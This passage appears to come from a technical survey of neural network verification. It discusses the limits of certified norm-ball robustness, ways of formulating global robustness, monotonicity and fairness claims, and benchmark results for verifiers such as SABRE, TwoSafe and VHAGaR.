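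Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this objection but is compatible with it. They consider a system that tries to certify every input it receives and declines to answer when certification fails. They show that if an attacker moves the original input by at most r, no altered input that the system accepts is an adversarial example. The original lies in the certified ball around the altered input, so both have the same label, though that label may have been wrong before the attack. An attacker who can exceed r may also move an image into a region where the system certifies the wrong label. The practical disagreement is over whether real attackers stay within r.

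Many harmless changes to an image exceed the certified radius. If a photograph has a sharp edge between black and white, moving it sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white. On a scale from 0 to 1, those pixels change by 1, about 32 times a radius of 8/255. Small rotations cause the same problem. A larger radius would not solve it, because a uniformly gray image, with every value at 0.5, is within 0.5 of every possible image. To be certified at that radius on both a cat and a dog, a network would have to give the gray image both labels, which is impossible.

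Researchers instead certify such changes through the parameters that define them, such as the angle of rotation. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) does this for networks of four to seven layers. The verification competition includes MetaRoom, a camera-movement benchmark with networks that recognize indoor objects. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimeter forward or back, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark converts each range of movement into lower and upper limits on every pixel, which ordinary verifiers can handle.

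Rewording a sentence has no obvious parameter. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. Its designers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a chatbot paraphrase it. The specification covers the smallest box containing all the variants. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model itself.

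Even among norm balls, a classifier protected under one measure of distance may not be protected under another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, cite tests of a classifier trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Its accuracy dropped to 35% under attacks limited by Euclidean distance and to 0% under attacks limited by the number of altered pixels. They prove that, in general, no single decision boundary is the most robust under every measure.

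Mangal and colleagues nevertheless defend norm balls as a minimum requirement. They argue that nobody can write down what it means for two images to look alike, and that a second network trained to judge likeness would also be open to attack. This is a good reason to require norm-ball robustness, but not to treat it as sufficient.

### How much of the input space the balls cover

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the space of all such images is a cube with 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1. A ball of radius 8/255, measured by the largest change to any value, is a smaller cube with sides of 16/255. Even if a verifier certified all 10,000 test images and none of the balls overlapped, they would fill at most

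10,000 × (16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰

of the space. Adding the 50,000 training images would increase this share only sixfold.

Nearly all of this space is meaningless noise, and natural images occupy a minute part of it, so the share of the cube covered is a poor measure of a network's quality. But this observation supports a claim about a system in use only if its input images come from the same distribution as the test images. In that case, about 35% of new images would get their own certificates from the first network for that radius, though the existing balls would still not cover the new images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that robustness in one set of neighborhoods does not imply robustness in others, and that a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally does not exist.

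Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study whether enough certified balls could cover the natural images and everything close to them. They treat the data as a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. An attacker can start anywhere on the surface and move up to a distance r off it, so the network has to be right throughout a layer of thickness r around the surface. That layer has as many dimensions as the whole space.

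The simplest such surface is a straight line, and the layer around it is a tube. Place certified Euclidean balls of radius r at intervals of r along the line. The balls overlap, so they cover the whole line. Halfway between two centers, however, they cover only a fraction

(3/4)^((d − 1)/2)

of the tube's cross-section, where d is the number of dimensions. This is 75% in three dimensions but less than one millionth in 101. Every natural input in this example lies inside a certified ball, yet an attacker who starts at a midpoint and moves off the line by the full distance r always leaves the certified region.

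According to *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), balls around a training set of realistic size cover almost none of this layer around the data when the input space has many more dimensions than the data. The balls around test points are therefore best treated as a sample for estimating how often certification succeeds. Protecting a new input requires running the verifier on it.

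### Why balls find some faults sooner than single tests

Testers can also use certified balls to find faults. A random test input lands in the toy network's faulty band, from 0.200 to 0.201, with probability 0.001. A ball of radius 0.01 touches the band whenever its center is between 0.190 and 0.211, which has probability 0.021. For a 95% chance of finding the fault, a tester needs 2,995 single inputs but only 142 balls. Each ball takes more work to check than a single input, so this 21-fold reduction in the number of checks may not save time.

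A certificate can fail even when the network makes no error in the ball. Balls centered within 0.01 of 0.6 also contain inputs with both labels, because the correct label changes at 0.6. The toy network's certified accuracy at this radius is therefore 95.9%, while its standard accuracy is 99.9%. Nearly half of its failed certificates occur at this correct boundary.

The advantage of balls depends on the number of dimensions and on the shape of the fault. Suppose that the fault is a cube in the middle of the input space and always has probability 0.001. In more dimensions, the cube needs longer sides to keep that probability:

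| Dimensions | Side of the faulty cube | Chance that a ball of radius 0.01 touches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.0083 |
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.44 |

A ball touches the fault if its center is in a slightly larger cube, whose sides are 0.02 longer. In one dimension, this larger cube is 21 times as long as the fault. In 300 dimensions, each side grows by only about 2%, but 300 such increases multiply the volume by 436. In ten dimensions, the volume grows much less than in either case, because each side grows modestly and there are few sides to multiply.

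These probabilities depend on the shape of the fault. If the fault depends on a single input value, the chance that a ball touches it stays at 0.021 in any number of dimensions. If the fault is 0.001 wide in each of ten dimensions, a single test hits it with probability 10⁻³⁰ and a ball touches it with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so neither method has a realistic chance of finding it.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, prove a related result for a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions. The error rate of any model on that data limits the average distance to the nearest error, so most inputs are close to an error even when errors are rare. The theorem does not cover natural images, which have a more complicated structure. Still, the first CIFAR-10 network in the competition misclassified 1,646 of the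 10,000 test images, and the search within radius 2/255 found errors close to another 1,092.

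## Writing a claim about the whole input space

One proof of a global claim would cover all inputs, so a system would not have to run a verifier on each new input. The difficulty is writing a global claim that a useful network can satisfy.

### Why robustness needs pairs of inputs

Checking local robustness starts with running the network once on the center of the ball to get its label. Any input in the ball with a different label is a counterexample. A claim about the whole input space has no fixed center to compare against. As Boetius and Leue point out, the output at one arbitrary input cannot reveal a violation of robustness, so a counterexample has to be two nearby inputs with different labels. In the toy network, which wrongly outputs "stop" between 0.200 and 0.201, the inputs 0.1995 and 0.2005 are such a pair.

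A requirement that compares two or more runs of the same system is a hyperproperty. The term comes from computer security, and *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines it formally. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, so each run can be checked alone, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented as a set of runs. One example from the paper is noninterference, a confidentiality policy under which the commands of users with secret clearance must not affect what other users see. A log of one run is not enough to check compliance, because the policy depends on what other users would have seen without the secret commands. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists robustness among the requirements that need such a comparison.

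A hyperproperty is a 2-safety property if two runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation. Global robustness has this form, so a verifier can treat it as an ordinary property of two copies of the network running side by side. Some hyperproperties have no finite counterexample. For example, no finite number of slow runs refutes a limit on a system's mean response time, since enough fast runs would bring the mean back down.

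Comparing the inputs that a system happens to receive does not establish the global claim either. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) proves this by starting with a classifier that has treated every observed pair of close inputs alike and changing its outputs only at two close inputs that have not been observed. The new classifier violates the claim but gives the same outputs as the original on every observed input.

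### Why the obvious definition fails

Let F(x) be the label that the network gives to x, and let ε be the largest distance at which two inputs count as close. The obvious way to make local robustness global is

for all x, x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: F(x) = F(x′)

Only a network that gives every input the same label can satisfy this. Any two inputs a and b can be joined by a sequence of points along the straight line between them, with neighbouring points at most ε apart. Under the claim, each point must have the same label as the one before it, so b must have the same label as a. In the toy problem, a hundred steps lead from 0 to 1 when ε = 0.01, and a smaller ε only makes the sequence longer. The same argument works on any connected input space, even one where the sequence has to follow a curve.

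Even a perfect classifier therefore violates the claim. The right answer is "go" at 0.599 and "stop" at 0.601, so a network that is correct at both inputs violates the claim for ε = 0.01. The definition does not distinguish this pair from 0.1995 and 0.2005, where the change of label is an error.

Gaps in the input space can break the chain of small steps between inputs. If pixel values come in steps of 1/255 and ε is smaller than that, no two different images are within ε of each other, so the claim is true of every network. Once ε reaches 1/255, at most 255 steps connect any two images, and the claim again holds only for networks that give every image the same label. Categories also create gaps, since no small step leads from "single" to "married". In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) describe earlier fairness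 verifiers that relied on these gaps by comparing only inputs in the same categories. The label could then differ between categories, but a continuous input such as income could never change it within one.

### Limiting how fast the scores change

Katz and colleagues replaced equal labels with similar scores. If fᵢ(x) is the score for label i, their condition is essentially

for all x, x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ δ for every i

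Near a boundary between labels, the two highest scores are almost equal, so they can change places while each moves only slightly. The correct change at 0.6 is then no longer a violation. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this definition, applying it to one output at a time. Its example is adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should lead to similar commands. The definition suits a controller well because the output is itself the action.

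Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that a limit on score changes does not capture what matters for a classifier, which is whether the label changes. In the toy network, for example, the score s(x), the score for "stop" minus the score for "go", rises or falls at a rate of 1 everywhere. A move of 0.001 changes s by at most 0.001, around 0.2 as well as around 0.6, so the network satisfies the claim with ε = δ = 0.001 despite its faulty band. The limit also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying s by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but raises the largest change in s from 0.001 to 1.

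A Lipschitz bound limits the rate of change and so covers all distances at once:

for all x, x′ in X: |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

This implies the previous claim with δ = Kε. Every ReLU network satisfies it for some K, so the claim is informative only if it gives a value for K. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) instead bounds how fast the difference between two scores can change, which directly gives a guarantee about labels. If that rate is at most L, and label j's score exceeds label i's by more than Lε at x, then j's score stays above i's within distance ε of x.

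For the toy network, L is 1. At x = 0.4 the score s is −0.199, so the answer stays "go" at every distance below 0.199. This guarantee is as tight as possible, since the edge of the faulty band, at 0.201, is exactly 0.199 away. Guarantees are rarely this tight, because L must account for the steepest part of the whole input space. The paper treats a smaller bound as a sign of greater robustness, but that comparison is valid only when scores are on the same scale, because dividing every score by ten shrinks both the bound and the leads without changing the guaranteed distance.

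A bound that applies only near x can be much smaller than a global one. However, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that for any finite set of inputs that a classifier's local bounds certify, another classifier exists that gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them all with its global bound. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

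### Allowing the network to abstain

Leino and colleagues also add an extra label, ⊥, which means "not robust here". Their definition of global robustness is

for all x, x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥, or F(x) = F(x′)

A chain of small steps can now go from one label to another through ⊥, so the network no longer has to give every input the same label. Regions with different labels must have a strip of ⊥ at least ε wide between them.

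Leino and colleagues build such a network from Lipschitz bounds. If Kᵢ bounds the rate of change of score i and j is the label with the highest score, the network keeps the answer j only if

fⱼ(x) > fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε/2 for every other label i

and outputs ⊥ otherwise. Each answer that it keeps is then robust within ε/2. Suppose that two inputs at most ε apart both keep their answers. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so the original network must give the midpoint the label of both inputs, and the two labels are therefore the same.

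With ε = 0.01, the toy network would abstain wherever s is between −0.005 and 0.005, on inputs from 0.195 to 0.206 and from 0.595 to 0.605. It would lose correct answers on 2% of the inputs and give no wrong ones, but this is because the faulty band is narrow. If the tent were 0.05 high and the faulty band ran from 0.2 to 0.3, the network would abstain only near its edges and would still answer "stop" from 0.205 to 0.295.

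A network that always outputs ⊥ also satisfies the definition, so the claim is informative only if we also know how often the network answers correctly. Leino and colleagues want the network to output ⊥ only on inputs unlike the real data. That is possible if the classes are well separated, but in the toy problem the classes meet at 0.6, so the network has to output ⊥ on some ordinary inputs.

### Exempting inputs with low confidence

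Another solution is to drop the requirement where the network's confidence is low, as it usually is near a boundary. Athavale and colleagues measure confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If j is the label with the highest score, then

conf(x) = exp(fⱼ(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

and their condition, for a threshold κ, is

for all x, x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: if conf(x) > κ, then F(x) = F(x′)

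Only the confidence for x has to exceed the threshold κ. Suppose that κ is 0.8 and that changing a few pixels changes the network's answer from "dog" with confidence 0.95 to "cat" with confidence 0.6. This pair violates the property, although a system that passes every answer with confidence below 0.8 to a person would never act on the answer "cat". *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a weaker, symmetric version that applies only if the confidence for both inputs exceeds the threshold.

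In their one-dimensional example, a network gives one label the score x and the other the score 0, so the label changes at x = 0. Confidence reaches 0.75 at a distance of ln 3, or about 1.10, on either side, so confident inputs with different labels are at least about 2.20 apart. The symmetric claim therefore holds for ε = 1.5, but the original claim fails because 1.1 is a confident input and −0.4, which is 1.5 away, has the other label.

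If a system outputs ⊥ whenever confidence is at or below κ, the symmetric claim is the same as Leino and colleagues' condition. The claim gives much less protection to someone who acts on every answer, whatever its confidence.

Both versions can also hold only because no input is confident enough for the requirement to apply. The toy network's confidence never exceeds 0.60, so with κ = 0.8 it satisfies both for every ε. Multiplying its scores by 1,000 keeps all the labels but raises the confidence at inputs 0.598 and 0.602 to 0.88. These inputs have different labels, so both versions now fail for ε = 0.01.

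Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, found the same problem in trained networks. They searched for the lowest threshold at which the original version held, then checked whether any input could reach it. For networks that predict income from census records, no input could reach the threshold when the tolerance was four or five steps on each numerical feature. They note that the 2024 study did not include this check.

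Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the lead of one label over its closest rival. For a label c, this lead is

m(x) = f_c(x) − max over i ≠ c of fᵢ(x)

and the claim is

for all x in X and every allowed change P: if m(x) ≥ δ, then F(P(x)) = c

The change P can be a move within a norm ball, a shift, a rotation, a brightness adjustment or a black square over part of the image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest δ that makes the claim true, which gives each class a measure of robustness rather than a pass or fail. They also define a targeted version that rules out only one new label, for designers who can tolerate a dog being misclassified as a cat but not as a truck.

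For the toy network and changes of up to 0.01, the bound for "stop" is 0.01. The correct boundary at 0.6 determines this value. In the faulty band the lead is never above 0.0005, so the claim exempts every input there. δ, like the limit on score changes, is in the units of the scores, so comparing it between networks can mislead.

Like local robustness, these definitions compare a network's outputs only with one another, so none of them distinguishes the correct change at 0.6 from the wrong one at 0.2.

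### The objection about meaningless inputs

For images, a global claim covers every combination of pixel values, nearly all of which are noise. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that specifications should cover only the inputs a network will receive in operation, because there is no reason to require any particular behavior elsewhere. Those inputs rarely have a precise definition, so specifications usually cover small balls around the training data instead, which again leaves the gaps between the balls uncovered.

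Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that their claim could in theory cover only meaningful inputs, but in practice they use the full input space, which contains those inputs. This is sound for proofs, because a claim that holds for all images also holds for all photographs. It is less useful when the claim fails, because the counterexample may be a pair of noise images that no camera would produce. Similarly, the smallest δ for which the claim holds over all images may be far larger than the smallest δ for photographs alone.

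The abstaining label makes the objection less serious because a network can output ⊥ on noise. Exempting low-confidence inputs helps only if the network has low confidence on noise, which training on photographs does not ensure. The objection also assumes normal operation, but an attacker who can submit any file is not limited to camera images, so the case for including noise is stronger for a system open to the public.

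### Requirements that are global without difficulty

Some requirements avoid both the collapse and most of the trouble with noise, because they rest on knowledge of what the inputs mean. Monotonicity is one. For an input i that should never lower the output, it requires

for all x, x′ in X: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

This is also a condition on pairs, but it allows the output to change in one direction, so a chain of steps does not force the output to stay constant. In the toy problem, the rule is that "stop" must never turn back into "go" as x increases. The change at 0.6 satisfies this rule, but the inputs 0.2005 and 0.3 violate it, so the rule exposes the faulty band without specifying 0.6. It would also expose a wider band, but a network that switched to "stop" at 0.4 would satisfy it.

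Small omissions can change the meaning of such formulas. Boetius and Leue's version for an output that must not increase constrains only input i and leaves the others free. Taken literally, it means that for any two inputs with the same xᵢ, neither output may exceed the other. The two outputs must therefore be equal, so the network's output can depend only on xᵢ.

Fairness between individuals can be stated just as directly, by requiring that two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, receive the same label. Kresse and colleagues check this with no tolerance on the other attributes. The label can still depend on income, because the rule applies only to applicants with the same income. Athavale and colleagues' 2024 definition also allows small differences in the numerical attributes. Without a confidence threshold, this would restore the collapse, because a chain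 of applicants could switch gender at every step while income rose slightly, forcing one label on all incomes.

The threshold can leave very little of the requirement. For a network trained on records of criminal defendants, Athavale and colleagues found a counterexample involving ethnicity at a threshold of 0.99 but proved fairness at 0.999. Boetius and Leue acknowledge that even the strict rule is a weak standard. A network that never receives the sensitive attribute satisfies it automatically, even though other inputs, such as a postcode, may reveal the same information.

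Rules for collision avoidance do not need pairs of inputs. One rule for the ACAS Xu networks is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A single flight state is enough to show that a network violates it. The rule can cover all flight states, but it restricts the output only where its condition holds. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) counts the ACAS Xu rules as global because they constrain sensor readings by their meaning, such as speed, distance and angle. Nearly every combination of these readings describes a situation that two aircraft could be in, so the objection about noise is weak here.

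Controllers allow a similar kind of rule over time. Let S be a set of safe states, such as those in which a car has enough room to brake, and let g(x, u) be the state that follows x after the action u. The safety condition is

for all x in S: g(x, f(x)) is in S

If the car starts in S, it is still in S after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. Certifying only a sample of states would not support this argument, because an action could take the car to a state outside the certified balls. The guarantee also depends on g. If g models braking on a dry road, a proof for every state in S does not cover the same car on ice.

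## Checking claims about the whole input space

A verifier can check the safety rule for a controller one run of the network at a time. Robustness and fairness compare two runs, which ordinary bound propagation does not handle. Self-composition, a technique from program verification, solves this by combining the two runs into one.

### Two copies side by side

Self-composition puts two identical copies of the network next to each other and treats them as a single larger network. If f takes m inputs, the combined network takes 2m, half of them for x and half for x′, and it outputs f(x) and f(x′) together. A claim about pairs is then an ordinary claim about this network. For robustness, the inputs must satisfy

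−ε ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε for every i

and the output condition is that the scores stay close or that confident labels agree. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues applied this idea to robustness with a confidence threshold, using Marabou, an existing verifier for single runs. Their networks had at most 15 ReLU units.

Larger networks are difficult to verify for two reasons. First, each additional unstable unit can double the number of pieces that a verifier may have to examine. With 20 unstable units there are up to 2²⁰ pieces, about a million, and with 40 there are up to about a trillion. Second, the input region is far bigger than a norm ball, so more units are unstable. Fukuda and colleagues counted the unstable units in two copies of a network with 1,034 units each. On average, 17 units were unstable when an eighth of the inputs could vary, and 406 when all of them could.

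The verification competition's query language could not express a claim that uses the same network twice until version 2.0, in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 50 monotonicity claims about ACAS Xu networks among the new instances written only in that version.

### Why the difference is easier to bound

The small network from the explanation of bound propagation shows what goes wrong when a verifier bounds each copy separately:

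h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 1 − h₁ − h₂

This time x₁ and x₂ can take any values from 0 to 1, and each may differ by up to 0.1 between the two copies. The outputs then differ by at most 0.2. The inputs (0.8, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5) reach this maximum, giving 0.4 and 0.2.

Over the whole square, the input z of each ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so a linear relaxation places ReLU(z) between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. The verifier has to allow for one copy being on the lower line and the other on the upper. This adds 0.5 for each unit, or 1 in total, and the difference between the inputs adds another 0.1. The resulting bound of 1.1 hardly improves for closer inputs and is still 1.001 when ε = 0.001.

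Difference-based verification follows Δz = z − z′, the gap between matching units in the two copies. Each layer takes two steps. The first is the weighted sum, where the constants cancel and the calculation is exact:

Δz₁ = Δx₁ − Δx₂

Δz₂ = Δx₁ + Δx₂

Both differences lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The second step is the ReLU, which never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so Δh always lies between 0 and Δz. If Δz ranges from l to u, with l below 0 and u above it, then

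l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l)

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, this becomes 0.5Δz − 0.1 ≤ Δh ≤ 0.5Δz + 0.1. The output difference is −Δh₁ − Δh₂, so

Δy ≤ 0.2 − 0.5(Δz₁ + Δz₂) = 0.2 − Δx₁ ≤ 0.3

By symmetry, Δy is at least −0.3. The lines are now only 0.2 apart, and the gap shrinks in proportion to ε.

| Method | Bound for ε = 0.1 | Bound for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds on each copy | 1.1 | 1.001 |
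| Linear bounds on the difference | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| True largest difference | 0.2 | 0.002 |

In a deeper network, Δh becomes the input difference for the next layer and the two steps repeat. Verifiers also bound each copy, because those bounds can make the ReLU step exact. If z and z′ are both negative, Δh is 0, and if both are positive, Δh equals Δz.

### Splitting on differences

The linear bounds above come from RaVeN, a 2024 verifier that does no splitting. SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, adds branch and bound to RaVeN. It splits on the sign of Δz, which shows which copy has the larger value at that unit, whereas an ordinary verifier would split on the sign of z.

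In the example, one split on Δz₁ lowers the bound to 0.2 for all pairs with Δz₁ ≥ 0. The pairs with Δz₁ ≤ 0 need a second split, on Δz₂. The bound is then 0.2 everywhere, which is the true maximum.

However, the method is not complete. If Δz is positive, SABRE can only infer that Δh lies between 0 and Δz, and no further split on Δz can narrow this range. Suppose a network subtracts one ReLU unit from an identical one, so it always outputs 0. After splitting on both differences, SABRE still allows one Δh to be 0 while the other equals Δz. An ordinary split, which fixes whether each unit is on or off, would remove the error.

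Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 claims that the outputs for close inputs differ by at most δ. SABRE first runs RaVeN and splits only if that fails, so its own count covers the additional instances:

| Benchmark | RaVeN alone | Added by SABRE | Total solved | Added by ordinary splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 67 | 109 of 230 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 31 | 54 | 85 of 156 | 27 |
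| MNIST, convolutional | 23 | 27 | 50 of 156 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 23 | 33 of 158 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 9 | 33 | 42 of 117 | 24 |

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The last column gives the better result from two versions of ordinary splitting. Time limits ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign instances. The choice of which difference to split also mattered a lot. With random choices, SABRE added only 44 ACAS Xu instances and 9 traffic-sign instances.

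Ordinary splitting did better than SABRE on CIFAR-10, mainly when the inputs were very close. At ε = 1/256 it added 16 instances and SABRE added 5, but at ε = 3/256 it added 4 and SABRE added 8. Fukuda and colleagues point out that small input differences already give narrow difference bounds, which leaves less for their splits to improve. The CIFAR-10 network also had many more unstable units than the other convolutional networks. A verifier that chose between the two kinds of split would probably do better than either alone, and they name this as future work.

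The image instances compare pairs of images, but they do not cover the whole image space. Both images must lie in a box around a seed image, within 12/256 of the seed at every pixel. For a 784-pixel digit, even the largest box fills only about 10⁻⁸⁰⁶ of the space. The claim is stronger than local robustness in one respect, because it limits the change between any two close images in the box, not only changes from the center. It does not apply to images outside the box, so the 33 solved CIFAR-10 instances do not prove global robustness.

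### Differential zonotopes

TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues introduced in June 2026, covers the full input range for most of its test networks. It checks whether labels agree when confidence is above a threshold. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, which contain the points reached from a center by moving along several fixed directions by independent amounts. Applying a weighted sum to a zonotope gives another zonotope exactly, while each unstable ReLU adds a direction to account for approximation error. TwoSafe propagates one zonotope for each of the two copies of the network and a third for the difference between them.

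The two inputs need to be close but not identical, and both must stay in the permitted range. For one input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

where a, b and c each vary from −1 to 1. The shared term 0.45a moves both inputs together, while b and c move them apart by up to 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved with Isabelle, a program for computer-checked proofs, that this form covers exactly the permitted pairs. Simpler forms fail. If both inputs used only a shared term, for instance, they would always be equal and the verifier would miss every counterexample.

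If a verifier split the input range at 0.5 and checked each half separately, it would never compare 0.49 with 0.51. TwoSafe splits on a, b or c instead. Cutting a at 0 produces one part with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another with inputs from 0.45 to 1, and every permitted pair falls in at least one of them.

The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each claim for ε = 0.001 within a two-hour limit. A lower threshold makes the claim stronger because it exempts fewer inputs.

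| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Only one input must be confident | Both inputs must be confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier from CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The 2024 verifier proved none of these claims. It ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples, partly because its approximation of softmax can be wrong by up to 0.40 with five labels. TwoSafe uses a simpler condition, which is that the top score leads every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), or about 2.20 for τ = 0.9. Confidence above τ is possible only when this condition holds, so the condition includes every input that the claim covers, though it may also include some with lower confidence.

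Network size was a poor predictor of proof time. The activity network has the most inputs and units, yet TwoSafe proved the claim at threshold 0.6 in 1.4 seconds, while the ACAS Xu proof at 0.7 took 6,742 seconds. One likely reason is that the activity network's training penalized large weights, which tends to make networks easier to verify. The guarantee is also narrow. Each sensor value ranges from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 is a two-thousandth of the range. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe found two close inputs with different labels, each with confidence above 0.6. Some inputs therefore exceed the threshold, so the proof at ε = 0.001 is not vacuous.

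### Searching for the lowest safe threshold

VHAGaR, the verifier that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built in 2024, finds the lowest safe threshold for the lead over rival labels. It does so by searching for the largest lead that an input can have and still change its label.

VHAGaR writes the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit has one such variable for each of the two copies of the network, set to 1 if the unit is on in that copy and 0 if it is off. Once these variables are fixed, the rest of the network is linear. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

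Any pair of images that breaks the claim gives the solver a lower limit on the threshold, and a relaxed version of the problem gives it an upper limit. Both limits are still valid if the solver runs out of time, so the claim is proved for thresholds above the upper limit and false for those below the lower one.

Two additions together made VHAGaR 78.6 times faster on average. The first uses a single variable for a unit that has the same value in both copies. For example, if the change is a black square over part of the image, this applies to any unit that receives no pixel from the square. The second runs an attack from 10,000 starting images before the main search, which gives the solver a good lower limit and a first guess for many variables.

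On a convolutional MNIST network with 550 units, and with up to three hours for each pair of labels, the average limits were as follows. They are percentages of the largest lead that any input can have:

| Change to the image | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23% | 44% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 49% | 59% |
| Brightness increased by up to 0.1 | 15% | 22% |
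| Rotation by 10 degrees | 80% | 81% |

The largest lead in the dataset was about 30% on this scale, so a guarantee for leads above 22% covers some real digits, and one for leads above 59% probably covers none. The proof for pixel changes of 0.1 is valid, but it appears to cover only inputs on which the network is more confident than on any real digit. For changes of 0.05, the limits are too far apart to tell whether a guarantee covers the digits on which the network is most confident.

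Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried estimating the threshold from a dataset of 70,000 images. For pixel changes of 0.1, they found failures at leads of up to 18%. VHAGaR found failures at leads of up to 49% because it can use any combination of pixel values. The estimate from the dataset would have been much too optimistic for the whole input space, although the additional failures may be on meaningless images.

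Across all tests, VHAGaR's upper and lower limits were 1.9 percentage points apart on average. Marabou's were 154.7 points apart, and its upper limits were often above 100%, which made them uninformative. The networks used to test VHAGaR had between 20 and 2,077 units, and its proofs cover every image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

### When a proof covers every state

Covering the whole input space is much more practical when there are few inputs. With six inputs, dividing each input's range into ten parts gives a million boxes, which is manageable, and many controllers have six inputs or fewer.

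The competition benchmark cersyve makes use of this. Its control tasks have two to six state variables, and its specifications cover the entire bounded state space. In each task, a small network called a safety certificate marks states as safe or unsafe. The verifier must prove that every state marked safe satisfies the task's constraints, and that the controller never moves the system from such a state to one marked unsafe. The benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and a model of the system's motion into one network, so an ordinary verifier can check both conditions without self-composition. The combined networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the 12 instances in the 2026 competition had a total time limit of about 18 minutes.

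ACAS Xu also has few inputs, but most of its standard claims cover a tiny part of the space. The five inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. TwoSafe's ACAS Xu proofs cover every angle, but only the largest 8% of distances, the fastest 5% of speeds for the aircraft itself and the slowest 5% for the other aircraft. Multiplying these shares gives about 0.02% of all flight states.

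Properties 1 and 2 of the benchmark's ten cover the same region. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the input space, and property 4 has no volume because it fixes the other aircraft's relative heading at a single value. Properties 1 to 4 each apply to all 45 networks, so they make up 180 of the 186 competition instances. Only property 7 covers every flight state, and the competition checks it on one network. The other five properties each cover about 0.1% of the input space or less. The competition winner settled all 186 instances, but that is far from proving that the networks are safe in every flight state.

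### Building the guarantee into the network

Another approach is to design the network so that its outputs cannot change quickly anywhere. This keeps the Lipschitz bound small and makes a search over pairs unnecessary.

A bound for the whole network follows from bounds for its layers. Let ‖W‖ be the greatest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch the distance between two inputs. ReLU never increases that distance, so a network with layers W₁ to Wₙ satisfies

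‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ × … × ‖W₁‖ × ‖x − x′‖

If training keeps every factor at 1 or less, the outputs cannot be farther apart than the inputs. With Euclidean distance, the gap between two scores changes by at most √2 times the distance between the inputs. If the top score leads by 0.5, the answer cannot change for any input within a radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. A system can calculate this radius for each new input after a single run of the network, whereas randomized smoothing may need 100,000 runs.

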